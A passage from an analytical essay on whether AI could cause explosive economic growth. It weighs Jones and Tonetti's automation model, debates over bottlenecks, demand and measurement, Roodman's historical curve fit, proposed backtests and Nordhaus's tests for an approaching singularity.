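Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. With their elasticity of 0.3, the formula above gives growth in output per worker of about 2.5 percent a year, close to the actual rate.

They also find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Automation therefore raised productivity mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

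The weak point is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate the share of each task that machines did in different years. They call this measurement heroic. If automation actually happened half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

To project future growth, they add a research process that uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. Better ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more output and more research. In one version, machines everywhere keep improving as they have in private business. Growth then rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In the other version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth starts at 4.2 percent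 and reaches about 10 percent in 2040.

In the long run, the result depends on whether people always have something essential to do:

| Tasks that need people | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share, forever | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |
| A share that shrinks toward zero | Growth rises very slowly toward 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |
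| None after some date | Explosive growth, but only after many decades | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the first row, growth falls because it eventually depends on how fast people improve at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If machines improve as they do in private business, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

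The middle row depends on a measure of increasing returns that plays the same role as λ/φ + β in the earlier models. Growth explodes if this measure is above 1. It is 0.95 in the first version and 2.06 in the second. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the measure would reach 1 if the initial pace of automation in private business were 1.75 percent a year instead of 1.7. Such a small difference would hardly change the forecast for this century, but it could change whether growth eventually explodes, so their data can't settle that question.

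Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's scenarios are too slow. The fastest one it discusses reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and raise growth to at least 30 percent. AI that could do most remaining jobs within a few years would fall outside Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, since even the computer industry took decades to automate its work. Their model is better evidence about AI that continues past automation than about AI workers that can replace people in nearly any job.

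### How severe the bottlenecks are

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, matters as much as the pace. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise US output by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, because software is about 2 percent of the economy. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive, roughly the share paid for work done at a computer, would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

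Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity of substitution between tasks below about a third implausible, because the US estimates they cite for capital and labor are all higher. But when wages rise, firms automate more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The elasticity between tasks is therefore probably lower than those estimates, though not necessarily as low as 0.3.

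The experience with computers supports a low value. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI that could also make that decision would remove this weak link, so the history of computers shows how much weak links limit output, but not how many will remain with AI.

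### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the task model, reviewed Davidson's report in 2021. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* (Jones), he called 30 percent growth very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks.

His best example is farming. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a combine harvester. Corn became far cheaper, but this did little to raise total output, because farming had shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent.

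When food limited population, a better harvest supported more people, who ate the food and did other work, so demand for food grew along with supply. A large improvement in one industry could therefore drive the population loop. Once higher output no longer led to more people, demand for corn was limited even as countries grew richer, so a large improvement in one industry now mostly lowers the price of what that industry makes. To drive a similar loop with AI workers, ideas must improve most of what people want, or at least most of what it takes to make more AI workers.

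Jones also doubts that adding more machines would help, even where AI can do all the work. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Better transport would need a new invention. He expects people who stand to lose from new technology, such as pilots, doctors and the owners of existing aircraft, to resist it.

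Davidson replied that output could grow a great deal without new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world output per person. Raising everyone to that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. Expert AI systems could also provide unlimited medical advice, teaching and therapy, or guide less skilled workers through practical jobs.

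Jones answered that most poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would solve these problems. Davidson thought a shortage of skills was also part of the explanation, and that AI could address it directly. This seems right, but a country with free medical advice would still need to build hospitals. The example of millionaires' consumption has a similar problem, because large houses in good locations and the services of other people also require more than ideas.

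Jones and Davidson also disagreed about the effect of making half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones said it would raise income per person by only 50 percent, while Davidson calculated that output would rise fourfold. Davidson stated an elasticity of 0.67, which gives his answer under the ceiling formula. Jones's answer implies an elasticity of about 0.37. Most of this dispute therefore comes from a difference in one uncertain number.

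By the end, Davidson and Jones were closer than their forecasts suggest. Davidson accepted that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI were limited to services. Jones thought 30 percent growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than indefinitely. A decade at that rate would meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

### Physical work and many small delays

In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debated the same question in 2023, asking whether growth would be at least ten times as fast as in the past century for at least a decade if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put the probability at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

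Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" instead of one decisive obstacle. Most jobs involve physical work, and robots may have to learn some of them as slowly as human apprentices do, because nobody has recorded the necessary knowledge. Crops take time to grow. People have only so many hours to watch films, and many prefer live performers and human teachers. New drugs need trials, buildings need permits, and many professions need licences. Some additional intelligence would achieve nothing overall, as when rival advertisers use AI to compete for the same customers.

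Besiroglu replied that firms could overcome bottlenecks by using far more AI. If AI could do 75 percent of tasks, ten times as many AI workers might have the same effect as doubling all human labor. This reply is weaker than it seems because the numbers fit an elasticity of substitution of about one third. At that elasticity, no number of AI workers could have a larger effect than that doubling if people stayed in their old jobs. Further growth would require people to move into the remaining tasks, as Besiroglu also expects, or AI to learn to do them.

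Besiroglu's better argument is that when most work becomes cheap, firms have a strong incentive to automate the remaining tasks, because those become the most expensive part of production. Clancy answered that firms have always had this incentive. Wages rose throughout the twentieth century, firms spent more on research, and machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators, but growth did not accelerate. Besiroglu thinks AI is different because earlier machines each automated a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once.

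I think Clancy's list is a good reason to expect delays, but a weaker reason to expect that growth will never be explosive. Many of his examples slow down a particular industry, and capable robots would remove several of them at once. But most of Besiroglu's replies assume that AI is already powerful enough to solve these problems. Besiroglu himself ended by suggesting that any probability between 25 and 75 percent was reasonable.

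### Land, energy and law

Besiroglu proposes three tests for a supposed resource limit. The economy must need the resource, have no way to replace it with advanced technology, and be unable to increase its supply about tenfold even with great effort. Clancy's example of rare earth metals might fail the second or third test.

Land and energy are more plausible limits on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for somewhat less than a hundredfold expansion. Even if output could grow only in proportion to land and energy use, with no gains in efficiency, a hundredfold increase would allow nearly 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

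These figures are generous, since a hundredfold expansion of cities would use up nearly all the farms and forests, and their owners and governments would object long before that. But even a tenfold expansion would allow almost nine years of explosive growth, and the calculation leaves out taller buildings and better crops. In practice, growth would depend on how quickly people could build on the land and collect the energy, much as data centers now depend on how quickly they can get electricity.

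Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of an unexpected bottleneck. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since farming began, and one major bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared during that rise. A simple statistical rule therefore suggests a 40 percent chance of another before growth accelerates tenfold. They think the real probability is lower, but a single past case is too little evidence for much confidence either way.

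Law could limit growth in the same way as a missing resource. If courts and hospitals must employ people for certain decisions, those decisions stay weak links however capable AI becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would keep such rules if they were extremely costly. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers took both abroad and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is evidence that governments find it hard to stop technology from spreading to countries that want it, but weaker evidence about whether a country can stop its own hospitals from using AI.

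Davidson argues that one permissive region would be enough, because it would either persuade others to follow or come to dominate the world economy. But if a region with 1 percent of GWP grew by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world by 3 percent, the region would need about 20 years to reach half of GWP. World growth would then be 16.5 percent, still well short of explosive growth.

### Who would buy the output

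Demand can limit growth even when production is easy. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the example of clothing, which families bought more of as prices fell, until their closets were full. They then spent the savings on health care, education and recreation. The same could happen with whatever AI workers produce. As people grow richer, they may care most about things that only other people can provide, such as childcare or service from a human barista.

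Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on human labor for 5 to 10 percent of current tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, they find that output could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. With an elasticity of one third and people keeping 25 percent of tasks, output could grow eightfold if displaced workers moved into those tasks. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu adds that human services would become very expensive relative to everything else, which would tempt some customers to accept machines.

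For an economy to grow a thousandfold, however, people would have to want far more of something. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth would come from better quality and new products, not larger quantities. Erdil gave the example of making flights more comfortable when planes can't get much faster. He also suggested thinking of explosive growth as the economy reaching its limits sooner than it otherwise would, and then stagnating.

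In an AI economy, investment in more chips, power plants and robots could partly replace the demand that a growing population once provided. But people make those investments because they expect to sell something eventually. If households don't want much more, there must be another reason to keep building, such as military competition or the wishes of AI systems that own property.

### Growth in what

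Korinek also reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on GWP Growth*, which begins with the question of what is supposed to grow. GWP counts final goods, which are things people consume or long-lasting equipment used to make them. A new data center counts as investment, but most of what an AI system uses as it runs, such as energy and server maintenance, is an intermediate good and does not add to GWP separately.

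He imagines two islands. People on one sell oil to the AIs on the other and buy remarkable services in return. Output on the AI island nearly doubles every year. On the human island, AI services are a small part of what people buy, and energy keeps getting more expensive, so measured output grows only modestly. If people always spent 2 percent of their income on AI services, doubling the quantity of those services every year would add only about 1.4 percent a year to human consumption.

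Korinek thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that AI takes off while the human economy stagnates by its own measures. Living standards could even fall as AI systems drive up the price of scarce resources. In a reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson similarly distinguished human GDP from AI GDP, and thought 30 percent growth could last longer in AI GDP.

For thousands of years, nearly all growth in GWP came from counting the food and clothing of additional people. The closest equivalent to food for AI workers is electricity, but statisticians treat the electricity they use as a cost of production. An AI economy could therefore repeat the old loop, in which more workers produce more ideas and support more workers, and still show much less growth in GWP than the historical series did.

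Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by official output statistics, but say they care more about physical changes such as energy use, chip production and military strength. They think measurement errors are unlikely to hide an explosion. Counting free online services, for example, would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. But Korinek's objection would apply even if statisticians correctly measured everything people consume and invest, because GWP would still leave out any separate value that the output had for AI systems.

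## How far a good historical fit supports the forecast

On suitable axes, GWP since 10,000 BCE lies close to a straight line that reaches infinity around the middle of this century. Some people find the graph persuasive in itself. A reader of *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* wrote that the essay and Open Philanthropy's research together made a solid case that this is the most important century in history. But a good fit could support several different claims:

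- Growth rates can change by large factors.
- Increasing returns are real, so growth accelerates when output can increase all the main inputs.
- The fitted numbers, and the dates calculated from them, apply to an economy of AI workers.

The history is strong evidence that growth rates can change, moderate evidence for increasing returns, and almost no evidence that the models' numbers and dates apply to AI.

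According to Davidson, GWP growth in Roodman's data first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Anyone in 1700 who ruled out growth rates never seen before would have been wrong. This conclusion doesn't depend on an equation or on whether growth rose gradually or jumped.

The long historical record also counts against forecasts that exclude large changes from the start. Davidson describes two statistical models of income per person that assume growth varies around a constant average. They forecast growth of about 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so 30 percent would be more than 25 standard deviations above the forecast. In a survey of experts, every respondent was at least 90 percent confident that growth in income per person would average less than 6 percent a year until 2100, but they had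 been shown growth rates only for 1900 to 2000. The longer record is a good reason to doubt this much certainty, but a weaker reason to expect growth of 30 percent, because it contains only two earlier tenfold increases in the growth rate, which took about 6,400 and 500 years.

The support for increasing returns is weaker because a single jump in growth also produces a positive B. However, the old data have an advantage over modern data because the population loop operated in the whole world economy before 1880, if it ever did. Davidson points out that labor has not been accumulable in the recent period, so modern growth can't show how the standard models perform when it is.

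### Why 2047 is not a forecast about AI

The fitted constants partly reflect how quickly extra output led to more adults and how much crowding on the land reduced output per person. Neither relationship applies to AI workers. With modern estimates of research returns, the scale exponent is about 0.24 instead of Roodman's 0.55, and the historical data can't provide the overall pace of growth.

In Roodman's preferred model, the median year in which gross world product becomes infinite is 2047. Davidson reports that the median for the first year of growth above 30 percent is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. The model has no variable for AI and treats the feedback loop as already running in 2019, with growth of about 7 percent. If the loop restarts only when AI can replace human workers, the forecast also needs a separate estimate of when that will happen.

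How long growth then takes to reach 30 percent depends on the growth rate at the restart and on B. From the equation growth rate = s · y^B, the time between two growth rates is

years = (1/B) · (1/starting rate − 1/final rate)

| Growth rate when the loop restarts | Years to reach 30 percent, B = 0.55 | Years to reach 30 percent, B = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 55 | 125 |
| 7% | 20 | 46 |
| 10% | 12 | 28 |
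| 20% | 3 | 7 |

Growth of 7 percent and an exponent of 0.55 come closest to Roodman's model and give a date of about 2039 if the loop is already running in 2019. With growth of 3 percent and an exponent of 0.24, the wait is more than six times as long. Very cheap AI workers could raise growth to 20 percent soon after they arrive, which would make the wait short even with the lower exponent. Choosing between these cases requires evidence about AI costs and modern research.

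The projected date also changes substantially with the historical data used. When Roodman fitted the model to population alone, the median year of infinity was 2175. With his preferred GWP series cut off in 2000, it was 2031, so adding 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. A different GWP series, also ending in 2000, gave 2022, which has already passed. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* also describes the projected date receding as time passes.

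Errors in the ancient figures have much less effect. When Roodman moved all the GWP estimates to the bottom or the top of their uncertainty ranges, the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043, respectively. But this doesn't make the date reliable. Davidson notes that the model will predict eventual explosive growth for any series in which growth rises on average, whether or not increasing returns caused the rise.

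Davidson also built a version that starts from the actual growth rate of recent years. Each time GWP grows by 60 percent, this model multiplies the growth rate by a factor drawn at random from past changes, with recent changes more likely. The median date for 30 percent growth moves to 2093, but there is still a 10 percent chance of it by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens. Davidson doesn't take the exact figures seriously, and would add a further delay if AI will not affect growth for some decades.

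If AI cannot replace human workers, Davidson would trust standard forecasts instead of these models. If it can, he would expect something between the forecasts of his own version and Roodman's, although he doubts that any model is a reliable guide to that situation.

### The case for an outside view

Roodman wants to add an outside view to forecasts of growth, and does not present 2047 as a literal prediction. An outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, starts from how often something has happened in the past instead of from the details of the present case. An inside view of this century is that population growth will slow, poorer countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Kahneman and Tversky found that people forecast better when they also consider an outside view.

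Roodman concludes from the conflict between the two views that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It could tend toward explosive growth or toward collapse. When he let production use up natural resources in his many-input model, output fell to zero just as it was about to explode.

This is a sensible use of the history, but the model's probabilities greatly overstate how certain the forecast is. Given gross world product in 2019, the preferred fit puts the chance that growth never explodes at about 1 in 10^69. That figure doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The same equation, fitted to a million years of data, implies that early humans had a 98 percent chance of never reaching explosive growth. Roodman says humanity may have been lucky, or the model may be substantially incomplete.

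An outside view is also hard to combine with substituting AI workers for population. It is appealing because it doesn't depend on a theory of why growth changed, but predicting that the old curve will return when AI replaces workers requires a theory of why the acceleration stopped and what would restart it. The forecast then depends on that theory, and the smoothness of the old curve adds little beyond its support for the theory.

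Garfinkel is more skeptical of the historical evidence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he concludes that we have less reason to expect explosive growth than we might otherwise suppose. He also finds that Kremer's model may no longer produce accelerating growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data.

A poor historical fit leaves less reason to believe the forecast, but still some. Garfinkel's review weakens the claim that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years, but it doesn't test what AI workers could do. Davidson adds that people who think growth rose in sudden steps can rule out explosive growth only if they can explain why there will be no more steps.

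### Whether blaming fertility rescues a failed model

A skeptic could say that the models' supporters are explaining away a failed prediction. The models predicted faster growth than the world has had since 1960. Supporters blamed falling birth rates, and now they say that AI will make the models accurate again. If they can excuse every failure in this way, the models' past successes give very little support to the forecast.

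Adding an assumption after a failed prediction is sometimes justified. In the nineteenth century, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, then found Neptune close to its calculated position. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. The assumption about Uranus was justified because astronomers could check it by looking for the planet. An assumption added to a growth model likewise needs evidence from outside the growth figures. Its effect should also be large enough to explain the error, and it should make predictions that could turn out wrong.

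Outside evidence supports the fertility explanation well. Birth records show the decline directly, and population was part of the theory before anyone needed it to explain a mismatch with the data. In a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee, which Kremer adapted, technological progress slowed population growth. But Lee was explaining a fall in fertility that had already happened, so the model did not predict it.

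It is less clear that the fall in births was large enough to stop the acceleration. Roodman's fit to data since 10,000 BCE implies that φ_A, the effect of existing technology on further research, is 0.2, and at that value the fall was too small. Davidson calculates that data starting in 1000 CE instead imply −1.3. If capital is the only other input that responds to output, growth stops accelerating at any value below about −0.67, so −1.3 is low enough. If skills respond too, as in Roodman's full model, the threshold is about −1.6, and −1.3 is slightly too high. Whether the fall in births explains the end of the acceleration therefore depends on the starting date chosen and on how far a richer society can keep raising people's skills.

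Falling birth rates also explain only one of the model's two large errors. They can't explain why growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the model predicted. Davidson accepts that important structural changes happened around the industrial revolution. This is plausible, but every additional explanation makes the simple equation's fit less impressive.

Davidson says that this time is different in one sense, because AI research would have to pay off far more than the average research of the past century, but the same in another, because labor would again increase with output. This fairly answers the charge that the failure after 1960 refutes the theory. But even if falling births fully explain that failure, it doesn't follow that AI workers can restore what was lost.

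Supporters could make that claim easier to test by saying in advance what kind of AI would count. Davidson's "virtual worker" is an AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. He thinks such AI would probably lead quickly to the robots that explosive growth also needs. In the models he studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30 percent after AI can replace workers, though he expects it to take only years.

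One possible test would count the loop as failed if firms widely use such AI and robots, at less than the cost of human labor, and GWP growth is still below 5 percent after 20 years. Without such a rule, supporters could always reply that AI is not yet capable enough.

### A backtest for the repair

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data and checks whether it would have predicted what came next. Roodman's backtest, which refits his equation to earlier data, shows errors in both directions. It can't show whether falling births caused the later ones, because population is not a separate variable in the equation. A more useful backtest would give population and technology their own equations and go through these steps:

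1. Estimate all the parameters from data up to 1880, including the returns to research. Using modern estimates of these returns would give away part of the answer, because they come from the period of steady growth.
2. Forecast GWP from 1880 to the present with population responding to output, as in the old loop.
3. Repeat the forecast with the actual population figures.
4. Make two simpler forecasts for comparison, one in which growth stays at its recent rate and one in which it rises once and then levels off.
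5. Score each method by the probability it gave to what actually happened.

If falling births explain the end of the acceleration, the forecast that uses actual population should show roughly steady growth in income per person, and the forecast that uses the old loop should be too high. If both forecasts are too high, something else must have changed, perhaps the returns to research. Researchers should repeat the exercise with other cutoff dates, such as 1800, 1850 and 1900, in case the result depends on choosing 1880.

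Perhaps the most likely result is that both forecasts are very vague. The old data fit a wide range of returns to research, some of which would let growth accelerate without a contribution from population. In that case the explanation could still be correct, but its supporters would be relying on modern estimates rather than the historical fit.

Even a clear success would be evidence only about what happens when the loop breaks. The closest tests of restarting it may be places where rising output attracted workers from elsewhere, such as the United States in the nineteenth century. But those workers could use ideas from the whole world, so one country's growth is weak evidence of whether more workers made world technology advance faster.

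### How much the history changes the forecast

An invented example shows how much better historical evidence could matter. Assume that AI can already replace human workers, and that there are only two theories of past growth. If the loop theory is right, the chance of explosive growth is 50 percent. If the industrial revolution was a one-off transition, the chance is 30 percent. Someone who considers the theories equally likely should put the overall chance at

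0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%

Now suppose that new archaeological evidence raises confidence in the loop from 50 to 70 percent. The overall chance becomes

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

Moving confidence in the loop theory from 50 to 70 percent requires fairly strong evidence, about 2.3 times as likely under that theory as under the alternative. Yet the forecast rises by only 4 points. Certainty about the loop would raise it to 50 percent, and certainty about the one-off transition would lower it to 30 percent.

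The effect on the forecast equals the change in confidence multiplied by the difference between the two conditional chances, here 0.2 × 0.2. Historical evidence therefore changes the forecast more for people who think that difference is large. If the chances were 60 and 10 percent, the same evidence would raise the forecast from 35 to 45 percent. But those people would need to explain why AI workers would be so much less effective if past growth had jumped instead of accelerating. Evidence about AI can have a larger effect because it may change both chances. If capable robots raised both by 10 percentage points, the forecast would rise by 10 points whether past growth had jumped or accelerated.

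Davidson's own estimate also depends little on the historical fit. He gives 80 percent weight to theories in which growth comes from ideas, partly because they explain the long-run record. He raises this to 90 percent because some other theories also predict explosive growth from AI, then lowers it to 80 percent because all the theories may fail in such new conditions. A 25 percent chance of an unexpected bottleneck reduces the estimate to 60 percent (0.8 × 0.75). If he gave idea-based theories only 50 percent weight, with half of the remaining weight on other theories that predict explosive growth and the later adjustments kept in proportion, the estimate would still be 50 percent.

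Erdil and Besiroglu go further and argue that the argument for explosive growth holds without the historical data. Their main reasons for expecting such growth are increasing returns, how fast the number of AI workers could grow, and the temporary boost from automating many tasks. They can calculate each effect from modern estimates. Epoch AI's *GATE* model doesn't need ancient population figures either, and Potlogea and Ho found that it produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected.

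Karnofsky takes a similar view in his note for Cold Takes, but accepts that the theoretical case would be somewhat less solid without the historical fit. He also uses the history to answer people who demand exceptional proof because transformative AI would break a long pattern of constant growth. A series of separate growth modes supports that answer almost as well as steady acceleration does, because growth was not constant in either case.

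Karnofsky's position seems more reasonable. The models can produce explosive growth without the historical data, but economists have never observed an economy in which AI workers could replace people. If the population loop did operate before 1880, that history is the closest thing to a real test of the mechanism, and without it people would have less reason to trust the models in new conditions.

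### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in recent data instead of extending a curve from the distant past. He devised seven tests of the hypothesis that rapid progress in information technology would drive such growth. As Davidson describes them, the tests use US data on productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. For example, if machines were becoming good enough to replace labor throughout the economy, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital.

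Five of Nordhaus's seven tests gave no sign that explosive growth was approaching. The other two showed movement in that direction, but so slow that simple extrapolation put explosive growth around 2100. Nordhaus also ran three of the tests on information technology alone. One suggested that explosive growth was more than a century away, another that it would come but with no date given, and the third that it would not come.

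Davidson proposes a similar check. In a model where capital and labor each have a fixed share in production and research, growth starts to accelerate by itself once capital's share passes about 75 percent. He puts the actual share at 40 percent, after a rise of about 5 percent in 20 years. Even if he means percentage points, which would be the faster rise, the share would take about 140 more years to reach the threshold at that pace.

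Nordhaus's data, which end in 2014, lowered Davidson's estimate of the chance of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed his view of the second half of the century. Later figures for total output also show no acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares the economy with the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a technological singularity. In the years it examines, real growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, because of the housing boom, and in 2021, because of the recovery from the pandemic. This check is simpler than Nordhaus's because it doesn't look at wages or capital's share.

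By 2026 the largest technology companies were rapidly raising their capital spending, but world growth had stayed close to 3 percent. One would expect an early rise in spending on computers if explosive growth were coming, but also if investors were too optimistic. A rising capital share of income across the economy would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that machines were taking over work from people.

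It is uncertain how much warning such tests would give. Davidson expects economy-wide figures on wages and capital to change before GWP growth does, but after the value of AI starts to rise quickly. Figures for the AI industry could therefore give earlier warning, but also more false alarms, because many small industries grow quickly for a while without affecting GWP growth.
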